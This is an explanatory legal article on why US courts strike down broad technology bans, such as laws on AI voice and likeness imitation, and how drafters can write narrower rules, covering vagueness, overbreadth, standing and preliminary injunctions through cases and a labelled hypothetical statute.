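# Broad bans on technology: why courts strike them down and how legislators can write narrower rules

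## What a broad technology ban is and how courts come to review it

A broad technology ban is a law that forbids a technology, or a whole class of its uses, without separating harmful uses from harmless ones. Legislatures tend to write such laws when a new tool has frightened people and nobody yet knows what most users will do with it. Companies and individuals subject to the ban can ask a court to block it, and in the United States they can often do so before the state has fined anyone. The court decides whether a constitution or another higher law permits the ban, not whether the ban is good policy. A challenger can win by showing that the ban is unclearly worded, covers too much lawful activity, or goes further than the harm requires.

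Lawmakers have long been quick to ban new technologies. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) traces this pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT and finds that wonder is followed by fear and then by legislation. He cites a tracker that lists more than 150 bills on artificial intelligence in the US Congress of 2023 and 2024. However, he opposes technology-specific statutes, and a collection of examples cannot show how often legislatures overreact.

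### What can a law ban?

A legislature that worries about AI copies of people can aim at four different things:

- Making the technology. A bill that Senator Becky Massey introduced in Tennessee in December 2025 would have made it a Class A felony, among the state's gravest offences, to "knowingly train" an AI to simulate a human being in appearance, voice or other mannerisms, as the National Law Review reported.
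- Offering it. The Tennessee General Assembly's *ELVIS Act* of 2024 makes a person liable for distributing a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce an identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness, if the distributor knows that the individual did not authorize it.
- Using it for a purpose. Since late March 2026 Ohio has forbidden the use of AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission in order to sell a product or produce intimate images, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*.
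- Spreading what it produces. A separate clause of the ELVIS Act lets people sue anyone who publishes or transmits their voice or likeness knowing that they did not authorize the use, as the law firm Skadden explained in *Tennessee Law Addresses Proliferation of Deepfakes* (2024).

Bans on making a technology and bans on offering it are both hard to target at misuse because the developer acts before any user does. A company that trains a voice model cannot know whether a customer will use it to rob a pensioner or to read a novel aloud, and the software is the same in both cases. Ohio's rule on use can prohibit only the harmful purpose. A rule for developers needs a substitute for the user's purpose, such as the "primary purpose or function" clause in the ELVIS Act. That clause covers a program that does nothing except clone a named singer but not a general speech program, even though a fraudster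 may be able to clone a voice just as well with the general program.

There are still good reasons to ban the tool itself. A state can find a dozen developers more easily than a million anonymous users, some of them abroad, and a ban takes effect before anyone gets hurt.

A ban can also define the technology too broadly or too narrowly. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), Massey's bill, began by defining AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans set. Spam filters and route planners meet that definition. If a drafter instead names one technique, the law no longer covers the technology once engineers change the technique.

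In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) quote David Collingridge's older point that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and that by the time the bad ones appear, the technology is often too embedded to control easily. They suggest looking at a rule's purpose to decide whether it should apply to a new technology. For example, a speed limit meant to reduce pollution should apply to driverless cars, but perhaps one that exists because human drivers react slowly should not.

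Senate Bill 1493 never reached a court in its original form. The National Law Review warned that it would criminalize core features of virtually every major chatbot, and the legislature turned it into a request for a study. TACIR (2026), the state commission that must carry out the study, records the change, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists the deadline as January 31, 2027. In the same session, the legislature passed a narrow rule that forbids a chatbot to present itself as a qualified mental health professional. This is only one session in one state, but it suggests that some of the broadest proposals are missing from the court record because legislatures narrow them or fail to pass them.

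### The example ban

An invented statute shows how much a single sentence can cover:

> No person shall develop, offer or use artificial intelligence that imitates a real person.

The penalty is $10,000 per imitation. The statute covers making, offering and using, and it names no purpose. It does not mention spreading, so a person who merely forwards a fake recording might escape. Here are five things that would break it:

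- A caller clones a young man's voice and asks his grandmother for bail money.
- Someone produces sexual images of a colleague without her consent.
- A comedian publishes a parody in which a synthetic governor sings his own budget speech.
- A clinic rebuilds a patient's voice from old recordings after illness has taken his speech.
- A film studio, with an actor's signed consent, dubs her lines into Spanish in her own voice.

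The caller commits fraud whatever tool he uses. Dickinson builds his argument on cases like this one, and Crootof and Ard agree at least that most existing law already applies to most new technologies. The example ban therefore only adds a penalty to the caller's existing crime, but it may be the only law that prohibits what the patient and the studio do. The sexual images are a harder case for Dickinson's view because a statute against secret photography, for example, does not cover a picture made without a camera.

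The penalty clause is also unclear about what counts as one imitation. A patient who speaks 200 synthetic sentences in a day owes $2 million if each sentence counts, but $10,000 if the voice counts once.

### Who can sue, and when?

A federal court will hear only a plaintiff who has suffered or faces a real injury, a requirement called standing. In the simplest case, the state enforces the ban by demanding $10,000 from a comedian, and she responds that the ban is unconstitutional. Gouzoules (2024), in *The Success of Pre-Enforcement Challenges to Antidiscrimination Laws*, contrasts this with the pre-enforcement suit, in which the affected party sues before the state enforces the law.

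People who sue before a law is enforced against them must show more than dislike of the law. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, treats such suits as the exception and asks whether enforcement is imminent, though it does not make people wait for a criminal prosecution before suing. In speech cases, a "credible threat of enforcement" is enough, according to the Media Coalition's summary of a 2014 Supreme Court ruling in a case where the group filed a brief. The comedian could probably meet that standard if she had a parody ready to publish and the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against her.

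A challenger must also choose how much of the law to attack. Idleman (2023), in *Facial v. As-Applied Challenges*, sets out the two options:

- In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff argues that the state cannot use the law against her own conduct. If the patient wins this way, he keeps his voice and the ban stays in force for other conduct.
- In a facial challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law is invalid as written. If she wins, the court invalidates all or part of it for everybody.

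Facial challenges are usually hard to win. In a 1987 ruling that Idleman quotes, the Supreme Court required the challenger to show that "no set of circumstances exists" in which the law would be valid. The example ban would survive that test because a state may punish fraud committed with a cloned voice. Judges have disputed how widely the 1987 standard applies, and the best-established exception concerns free speech. Under the overbreadth doctrine, as Hartnett (2012) explains, a challenger whose own conduct has no constitutional protection may rely on the protected conduct of other people. In principle, even the fraudster could challenge the example ban on the ground that it also covers the comedian. Courts allow this to prevent a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech because they fear the law might apply to it.

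Some scholars doubt that the two kinds of challenge are distinct. The First Amendment Encyclopedia cites Richard Fallon of Harvard, who argues that every challenge starts with a particular litigant resisting enforcement against herself. Even so, it is easier to get an entire ban struck down if the court sees it as a law about speech.

### What does a preliminary injunction decide?

Lawsuits over statutes can take years, so challengers usually ask first for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the law while the case goes on. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show four things:

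- She is likely to win the case in the end.
- She is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. A mere possibility of harm is not enough.
- The balance of hardships favors her.
- The order would serve the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups had won restrictions on the Navy's sonar training off California to protect whales, and the Navy contested two of them. The Court lifted both because it thought the need to train sailors plainly outweighed the harm, without deciding whether the groups were right about the underlying law. A judge who refuses to enjoin a technology ban may likewise leave its validity undecided. Speech cases are often different because courts treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm, so the decision depends mostly on whether the challenger is likely to succeed.

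An injunction that the plaintiff wins is provisional too. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) stresses that judges grant it on less formal procedures and less complete evidence than a trial involves. In one case the opinion describes, protesters won an injunction against a rule on beach attire the day after they sued, held their nude protest, and later lost when the judge considered the rule in full. In a March 2026 concurrence reproduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wrote that the word "likely" matters because the court's assessment is preliminary.

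Courts never issue a final ruling on some suspended laws. *Lackey* concerned a Virginia statute that took away driving licences over unpaid court fines. A judge suspended the statute in December 2018, the legislature repealed it in April 2020, and the case ended without a decision on whether the statute was valid. The Supreme Court then held that the drivers who sued could not recover their attorney's fees, because they had won only a preliminary order. A state that expects to lose can therefore repeal its ban and avoid paying the other side's lawyers under the fee statute in that case, although the majority called the fear of such tactics speculative.

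An injunction may also protect only some people. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts likely lack authority to issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If the comedian alone wins an injunction against the example ban, the studio may still face the penalty.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) followed 34 cases in which courts had blocked federal policies nationwide before that ruling. A year later, 14 of the nationwide injunctions remained in effect. Reviewing courts had vacated five, plaintiffs had dropped five cases, and most of the rest had ended in narrower orders, class-wide orders, stays or final rulings. The cases concerned federal executive policy, so the proportions do not carry over to state technology bans, but they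 do show why the number of injunctions is a poor measure of how many laws courts finally strike down.

### Which test applies?

The test depends on the legal ground that the challenger chooses. The table applies each ground to the example ban.

| Ground | Argument against the example ban | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | It forbids parody and other protected expression | Strict or intermediate scrutiny, and overbreadth |
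| Fair notice | Nobody can tell what "imitates" covers | Vagueness |
| Federal supremacy | A federal law displaces it | Preemption |
| Ordinary economic regulation | It burdens a business for no good reason | Rational-basis review |

Strict scrutiny, the hardest US test for a law to pass, requires the law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Intermediate scrutiny requires it to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review requires only that the law be rationally connected to a legitimate purpose. Courts in Europe, Canada, India and elsewhere use proportionality review, in which they consider whether a measure has a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary, and fairly balances benefit and burden.

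Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law can displace a state law, however well drafted, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. Adkins and Pepper (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, explain that this can happen expressly, through words in a federal statute or regulation, or by implication. The earlier edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), describes the implied forms. Suppose Congress required hospitals to give synthetic voices to patients who cannot speak. A hospital could not obey both Congress and the example ban, which is impossibility preemption. If Congress only paid for such voices to spread their use, the ban might be preempted as an obstacle to that purpose. If Congress regulated AI imitation so thoroughly that it left states no room to act, that would be field preemption.

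Whether a president can achieve the same result is in dispute. Executive Order 14365 sets out a national AI policy at odds with state AI laws, and the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts at a January 2026 webinar for state legislators expected lawsuits over the order. The privacy group EPIC contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC's argument looks stronger against an executive order alone than against a regulation that an agency issues under authority from Congress, because a valid regulation can preempt state law.

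### Do broad bans fail more often, and is breadth the reason?

A broad ban can lose for reasons other than its breadth, such as a federal statute or the state's poor evidence, and a narrower ban might have lost for the same reasons. Timing may also matter. In his work on antidiscrimination laws, Gouzoules disputes the assumption that a court should reach the same result whether the suit comes before or after enforcement. If he is right, and if broad bans attract more suits before enforcement, they could lose more often for that reason alone.

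Several kinds of evidence help show how broad bans fare in court and what they do to lawful activity. Court opinions give the judges' reasons, but only for laws that somebody challenged. A struck-down law and its replacement allow a closer comparison, because the state and subject stay the same while the wording changes. Counting cases can give a failure rate if someone has also counted the laws nobody challenged. Surveys and experiments can measure how much lawful activity people give up under a broad rule. Broad bans that have stayed in force for years most directly test the claim that such bans tend to fail, at least where a challenger took them to court and lost.

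## Vagueness: when a ban does not say what it forbids

In the United States, a law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. Courts derive this rule from the Constitution's ban on taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. The usual statement of the test comes from *Grayned v. City of Rockford*, a 1972 case about noise near a school, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted at length in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). A law must give people a reasonable opportunity to know what it prohibits, so that they can obey it, and must set explicit standards for the officials who apply it. Without those standards, "policemen, judges, and juries" end up making policy case by case.

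The Supreme Court relied on the second concern in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). California required people who loitered or wandered on the streets to show police "credible and reliable" identification on request, and police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in two years. The Court struck down the requirement because the law did not specify what identification was sufficient, which left each officer to decide during the stop.

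In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court found both defects in one clause. A federal statute imposed at least 15 years in prison on certain repeat offenders. Under the clause, any earlier crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another" counted toward that sentence. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, such as fleeing from police, and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court had tried to apply the clause in four earlier cases before holding it vague.

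A vague law can also have a chilling effect before anyone enforces it, because people who cannot tell what it forbids tend to avoid some lawful conduct too.

### What makes the test stricter or more lenient?

Courts require more clarity from some laws than from others. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Supreme Court explained that business regulation faces a less strict vagueness test because its subject is usually narrow and because companies can be expected to read the law, or ask an agency about it, before they act. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in criminal laws, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. The Court said that perhaps the most important factor is whether the law threatens a constitutional right such as free speech.

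The table applies these factors to the example ban.

| Feature of a law | Usual effect on the test | The example ban |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | Stricter | Money only, but $10,000 per imitation |
| Restricts speech | Stricter | Yes, parody for example |
| Requires knowledge or intent (scienter) | More lenient | No such requirement |
| Regulates only businesses | More lenient | No, it binds everybody |
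| An agency can clarify it | More lenient | No agency named |

A court may apply the stricter test even to a law labeled civil. The ordinance in *Hoffman Estates* imposed only fines, but the village's lawyer admitted it was "quasi-criminal", and the Court thought its stigma might justify a relatively strict test. A court could reach the same conclusion about the example ban's penalty.

### How a law on drug paraphernalia survived

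*Hoffman Estates* is a useful model for technology laws because the goods involved had both lawful and unlawful uses. In 1978 the village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, began requiring a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A licensed shop had to record each buyer's name and address and let police inspect the list. A local store, The Flipside, sold records and novelties along with pipes, rolling papers and a mirror painted with the word "Cocaine". When the owner asked which goods needed a licence, the village attorney advised him to clear one section of the store "for his protection". The owner cleared it, and the store then sued.

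A federal appeals court struck down the ordinance because of hypothetical cases, such as a paper clip on sale next to *Rolling Stone* magazine. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It said that the appeals court should have started with Flipside's own goods, and it found that both halves of the phrase clearly covered some of them:

- "Designed for use" refers to features that the manufacturer built in. A roach clip, which holds the end of a marijuana cigarette, qualifies, and the police chief testified that he had never seen one used for anything else. An ordinary tobacco pipe does not qualify.
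- "Marketed for use" refers to how a shop deliberately displays its goods. Flipside had placed *High Times* and a marijuana growers' guide close to its pipes and papers. The Court reasoned that a retailer could hardly market an item for a use without intending that use, so the phrase contained its own scienter requirement.

The Court found the ordinance clear enough because it tied the words "items, effect, paraphernalia, accessory or thing" to an unlawful purpose, and Illinois law already specified which drugs were illegal. The Court agreed that those words by themselves did not identify any type of merchandise.

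A legislature could copy this approach and regulate voice software "designed or marketed for" impersonating people without their consent. The word "marketed" would cover a company that advertises its product as a way to get past a bank's telephone checks. "Designed" would probably be less useful for software than for roach clips, because a general speech model is built the same way for honest and dishonest users.

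The case is a limited guide to bans, because the village required a licence and forbade only sales to minors. The Court also found that the ordinance did not restrict speech as such. Village officials disagreed about what it covered and relied heavily on police officers' judgment, but the Court left that problem for a later case because nobody had yet enforced the ordinance unfairly.

The Court has also weakened the *Hoffman Estates* requirement that a challenger show a law is vague in all of its applications when the law does not affect protected rights. In *Johnson*, the Court rejected the idea that a vague provision is valid merely because some conduct clearly falls under it. Lower courts have since disagreed about how much of the 1982 rule is left. A person whose own conduct is clearly forbidden still has a hard time winning by arguing that the law is unclear for somebody else.

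### Which phrases failed in California's children's code?

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 regulates online services that people under 18 are likely to use. It carries penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before the code took effect. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit kept a preliminary injunction against five of the code's provisions in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* because they were probably vague. Four restricted how businesses could use children's data, and the fifth restricted "dark patterns", interfaces that undermine a user's ability to choose.

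The problem was a few undefined phrases. One provision barred businesses from using a child's personal information in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or "well-being". California gave clear examples, such as using the data to connect a child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. The court replied that these were extreme cases and that the hard ones involved lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. Because the provision referred to "a child", a service with millions of young users might also be liable for how any one of them reacted.

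Other provisions let a business profile children or reuse their data if it had a compelling reason to think this was in the "best interests of children". California pointed out that family courts have long applied a similar standard. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the standard is clear in family court, but only because a judge there considers one child, using a detailed record. A website would have to decide in advance what was best for every child who might visit.

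The words "reason to know" did not make the code clear enough, although a scienter requirement had helped the village in *Hoffman Estates*. A shopkeeper knows whether he is selling a pipe for use with marijuana, but a company cannot know whether it is causing "material detriment" without being told what counts as detriment. The definition of "dark pattern" did not help either, because it described the interface without clarifying the forbidden harm.

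Much of the code survived this appeal. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunctions against the law as a whole and against a rule that businesses must either estimate the age of child users or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children. NetChoice had challenged both on free speech grounds, but the court held that the group had not shown the full range of businesses and activities that the law covered. The court sent those questions back to the trial judge, so California's victory was not final. A separate duty to write reports on risks to children has remained blocked since an earlier appeal in 2024.

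Marmor (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* that the failed phrases also appear in other states' design codes. Those codes may therefore face similar challenges. Ariel Fox Johnson (2026) is more optimistic about what legislators can learn from the ruling in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*. She filed a brief supporting California's code for the advocacy group Common Sense Media.

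The drafters of California's law named a bad outcome and left businesses to work out which conduct would cause it. The law did not ban a technology, so a law can be vague without being a broad ban.

### What happened to the Colorado AI Act?

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was not a ban either. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", for example in hiring or lending. In April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law before it took effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) raised several constitutional claims, and its vagueness claim included these allegations:

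- A system was "high-risk" if it was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, and this included any AI-generated content that someone used as a basis for the decision. xAI argued that this covered virtually all uses of AI.
- The law exempted efforts to "redress historical discrimination" without saying how far back the history went.
- The terms "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" had no definition.
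- The state attorney general would both write the rules and have the exclusive power to enforce them.

The objection to "reasonable care" is among the weaker ones, because courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for generations. The attorney general's power to write rules may count in the law's favor, because *Hoffman Estates* treats such rules as a way to cure vagueness. The complaint about "virtually all uses" is mostly about breadth rather than vagueness. The question about historical discrimination may be harder for the state to answer.

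No court has decided any of this. The United States joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24, and three days later a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause the case. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the order bars the attorney general from starting enforcement over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. xAI must file the motion within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The docket showed no ruling as of mid-November 2026.

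The legislature acted before the court did. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) reports that on May 14, 2026, the governor signed a law that repealed and replaced the 2024 Act and dropped the duty of reasonable care. The new law also dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and instead applies the state's existing discrimination laws (DLA Piper, 2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The old Act never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), so it should not count as a law that a court struck down for vagueness.

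The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), has prompted similar complaints. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and covers automated technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision". CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, objects that this includes any output that is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor. It prefers California's wording, which applies only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. That wording would make the law narrower, but people could still dispute what "substantially" means.

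The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) proposed rules in August to clarify the law. Its staff also said that early enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise does not bind the state and that nobody has defined its terms. Although a rule can make a law clearer, a promise like this leaves officials with as much discretion as before, so he has a point about arbitrary enforcement.

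### Clear words can still cover too much

A definition can be too broad without being vague. Flipside complained that the village's ordinance might affect innocent uses of its goods, and the Supreme Court answered that Flipside was confusing breadth with vagueness. If a state court read the ordinance to prohibit the sale of all pipes, the Court said, a seller of corncob pipes could not call it unclear, because he would know that he could not sell them.

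A bill introduced in the Michigan House in 2025 to ban online pornography also targeted "circumvention tools" and listed virtual private networks (VPNs) among them. A VPN sends internet traffic through an encrypted connection. It can get around a website block, but companies also use VPNs to let employees work safely from home. Because the bill named VPNs, a VPN seller would have little basis for arguing that it was too vague to follow.

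Critics of a Massachusetts facial recognition bill said its definition would cover phones and social networks. Many phones unlock by recognizing their owner's face, and social networks have used similar software to suggest names for people in photographs. If the critics were right, the drafters defined the technology by how it works, even though they were worried about particular uses of it, such as surveillance. The main legal objection to such a definition is overbreadth if it restricts speech. Otherwise, a court may apply only rational-basis review.

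### Can a court cure a vague law?

Defenders of a broadly worded law can reply that some vagueness is unavoidable. The Court in *Grayned* said that nobody can expect mathematical certainty from language, and it upheld the noise ordinance in that case. A legislature that listed every forbidden device would have to amend the list with each new product. Courts can often solve the problem with a limiting construction, which keeps the law in force but reads it more narrowly.

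*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) shows how much a narrow reading can change. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by "exceeding authorized access". Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The government argued that his improper purpose made the search a crime. The Supreme Court held instead that the phrase covers people who enter parts of a computer system that are off limits to them. The Court warned that the government's reading might make a criminal of an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

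The case only partly supports the idea that courts can repair vague laws. The Court based its decision on the statute's text and did not hold that the broader reading would have been unconstitutional. Congress had written the phrase in 1986, so people lived with the uncertainty for 35 years, and lower courts disagreed about it for much of that time. Even then, the Court did not decide whether a written policy can put part of a system off limits or whether that requires a technical barrier such as a password.

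*Van Buren* also concerned a federal law. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a federal court reviewing a state technology ban must consider any narrower reading offered by a state court or enforcement agency. But only the state's own courts can finally settle what the ban means. If a company sues in federal court before the ban takes effect, there may be no such reading yet.

### Is the example ban vague?

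The example ban does not define "artificial intelligence". A program that learns a voice from recordings fits almost any definition. It is less clear whether the term covers a pitch-correction tool or an old video game that draws a caricature from fixed rules.

A definition would help, but it might replace an unclear term with a clear but very broad one. Colorado's new law defines automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* describes how the drafters then had to exclude calculators, databases, firewalls and some spreadsheets.

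The word "imitates" is the bigger problem. It clearly covers the caller with the cloned voice. These cases are less clear:

- A program writes a story in the style of a living novelist.
- A developer invents a voice that happens to sound like a real newsreader.
- A patient speaks through a synthetic copy of his own voice, and it is unclear whether a man can imitate himself.

The ban does not specify how close the resemblance must be, who judges it, or whether anyone has to be fooled. An official could therefore pursue people who mock the governor and ignore those who flatter him, which is the danger the Court identified in *Kolender*. Adding "knowingly" would help the developer of the invented voice, who did not know about the newsreader, but not the novelist's imitator, who knows what the program does without knowing whether it legally counts as imitation.

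The patient and the developer therefore have plausible vagueness claims, but the caller does not. The comedian's claim is weak, because a synthetic governor singing in the governor's voice is an imitation in any ordinary sense. Her better argument is that the ban forbids protected speech.

A state court might try to save the ban by reading "imitates" to mean "deceives people into believing they are seeing or hearing the real person". The caller would still be liable, and the comedian, the patient and the studio would probably be safe. But so would someone who made sexual images of a colleague and labelled them as fake, even though the legislature may have passed the ban partly to stop such images.

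## Overbreadth and tailoring in American free speech law

The comedian with the synthetic governor can argue in two ways that the example ban forbids speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court compares the protected speech a law forbids with the conduct it may lawfully forbid. Under a tailoring requirement, the court compares the restriction with the state's reason for it. Neither argument works if the law restricts no speech, and the two sides in technology cases often disagree about whether it does.

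### How does a court test for overbreadth?

The modern test comes from *Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973). Oklahoma restricted the political activity of its civil servants, and employees who had campaigned for their boss argued that the law might even stop a colleague from wearing a campaign button. The Supreme Court refused to strike down the whole law for that reason. It called overbreadth "strong medicine" and required the overbreadth to be substantial in comparison with the law's "plainly legitimate sweep". A court therefore takes four steps:

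1. It construes the law to settle what it covers.
2. It lists the applications that the Constitution allows.
3. It lists the applications that would punish protected speech.
4. It asks whether the unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to the constitutional ones.

How a court interprets a law can decide the case, as it did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had promised hundreds of noncitizens a path to citizenship that did not exist. Prosecutors charged him under a federal law against "encouraging or inducing" illegal immigration. The Ninth Circuit read those words as criminalizing immigration advocacy and held the law overbroad.

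The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two in *United States v. Hansen*. Justice Barrett (2023) read "encourage" and "induce" in their criminal-law sense of intentionally soliciting or helping with particular unlawful acts. On that reading, the law still covers smugglers and document forgers, but not a minister who tells an undocumented family that they are welcome in his church. Hansen also could not point to one prosecution for protected speech in 70 years. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had rewritten the statute, since Congress had deleted "solicit" from an earlier version.

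Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately to question the overbreadth doctrine itself, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text or history. Courts can still use the doctrine to strike down a law, as the Supreme Court did in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) with a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty.

### How overbroad is the example ban?

Suppose that people in the state make 1,000 AI imitations of real people in a year. The numbers in this table are invented.

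| Use | Imitations | May the state punish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent calls | 450 | Yes |
| Sexual images made without consent | 150 | Probably |
| Parody | 200 | No |
| Film dubbing with the actor's consent | 150 | No |
| Patients speaking in their own voices | 50 | No |

The ban has 600 constitutional applications and 400 unconstitutional ones, and a court would very likely call 400 substantial. If fraudsters had instead made 980 of the imitations and comedians the other 20, a court would probably leave the same ban in force and let the comedians bring as-applied challenges. Whether a law is overbroad therefore depends partly on what people do with the technology, which a legislature may not know when it acts early.

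Courts weigh how realistic each application is, how much the speech matters and how severe the penalty is. They do not actually count the applications, because nobody has the figures. A count would also miss every parody that a comedian never made because she feared a $10,000 fine.

Reading "imitates" to require deception would remove most of the 400 unconstitutional applications. *Hansen* offers only limited support for that reading, because criminal law has long used "induce" to mean soliciting a crime but has no similar history of using "imitate" to mean fraud.

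### Why are facial challenges harder after *Moody*?

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large internet platforms could remove or rank users' posts. NetChoice challenged both laws on their face, and federal appeals courts reached opposite results. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court set both decisions aside because neither appeals court had analyzed the facial challenge properly. The courts had concentrated on curated feeds such as Facebook's, but the laws might also have applied to direct messages, payment apps or online marketplaces, where a platform may not be expressing anything.

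The U.S. Supreme Court kept the overbreadth test but required lower courts to carry out every step. They must determine which activities and companies a law covers, decide which of its applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the constitutional ones. In April 2025, the Fifth Circuit (2025) lifted an injunction against a Mississippi law because the trial judge had not done this. The Ninth Circuit did the same with two of the injunctions against California's children's code.

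As a result, a state can benefit from writing a broad law, because a challenger must then investigate more applications. To challenge the example ban as a whole, the comedian would have to explain how it applies to video games, hospital voice software, and security firms that use cloned voices to test a bank's telephone checks. She may prefer to challenge only its use against parody.

### Which level of scrutiny applies?

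A court cannot list a law's unconstitutional applications until it knows how strictly to review them. Justice Neil Gorsuch restated the main rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a case about talk therapy. A law that regulates speech because of its subject or message is "presumptively unconstitutional" and must pass strict scrutiny. The usual pattern is as follows:

| What the law does | Usual review |
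|---|---|
| Forbids one side of a debate | Almost always invalid |
| Restricts speech because of its subject or message | Strict scrutiny |
| Restricts speech whatever its message | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally | Intermediate scrutiny or less |
| Makes businesses disclose plain facts in commercial speech | More lenient review |
| Punishes fraud or defamation | Usually no strict scrutiny |

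*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) shows how easily a law can become content-based. An Arizona town let people put up larger signs for a political campaign than for directions to a church service. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny, even though the town was not hostile to the church, because the limits depended on what a sign said. In 2022 the Court added that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it.

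The example ban is hard to classify as content-based or content-neutral. An official must examine a recording to decide whether it imitates somebody, and the ban applies to recordings of people but not of birds or trains. The state would reply that the ban concerns a method of making recordings and applies to any message. That reply is plausible for a ban on all imitations, but it would not work for a ban on imitations of candidates before an election, because that ban depends on the political subject of the recording.

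### What does tailoring require?

Under strict scrutiny, the state bears the burden of proof, and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how heavy that burden is. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors. The state cited studies that found a correlation between the games and aggression, but the Supreme Court wanted evidence that the games caused harm. The effects in those studies were also small, and one researcher had found similar effects from cartoons.

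The Court found the law too narrow to prevent the supposed harm because it did not cover violent books or cartoons and let any parent, aunt or uncle buy the games for a child. The Court also found it too broad as a way to support parents, since some parents did not mind the games. The industry already had a rating system that helped parents choose.

Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding because the state need not choose the least restrictive option. Massachusetts failed even this test in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). The state had barred most people from coming within 35 feet of abortion clinic entrances to prevent obstruction and harassment. The challengers wanted to talk quietly to women entering the clinics. The Supreme Court accepted that the rule was content-neutral but found that Massachusetts had not seriously tried narrower measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked a doorway.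 The state could not name one prosecution under its existing laws in at least 17 years, and its evidence of crowding mostly concerned one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings.

The level of scrutiny still matters because some restrictions pass the intermediate test, including the Texas age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) and the federal law against TikTok. The example ban would probably fail both tests, because forbidding a studio to dub a consenting actor does nothing to stop fraud. After *McCullen*, a judge would probably also ask how often the state had prosecuted voice-cloning fraud under existing laws.

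### Is computer code speech?

A ban on developing software may not restrict speech at all. Judge Krause reviewed a series of federal appeals court cases on this question in the Third Circuit's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026).

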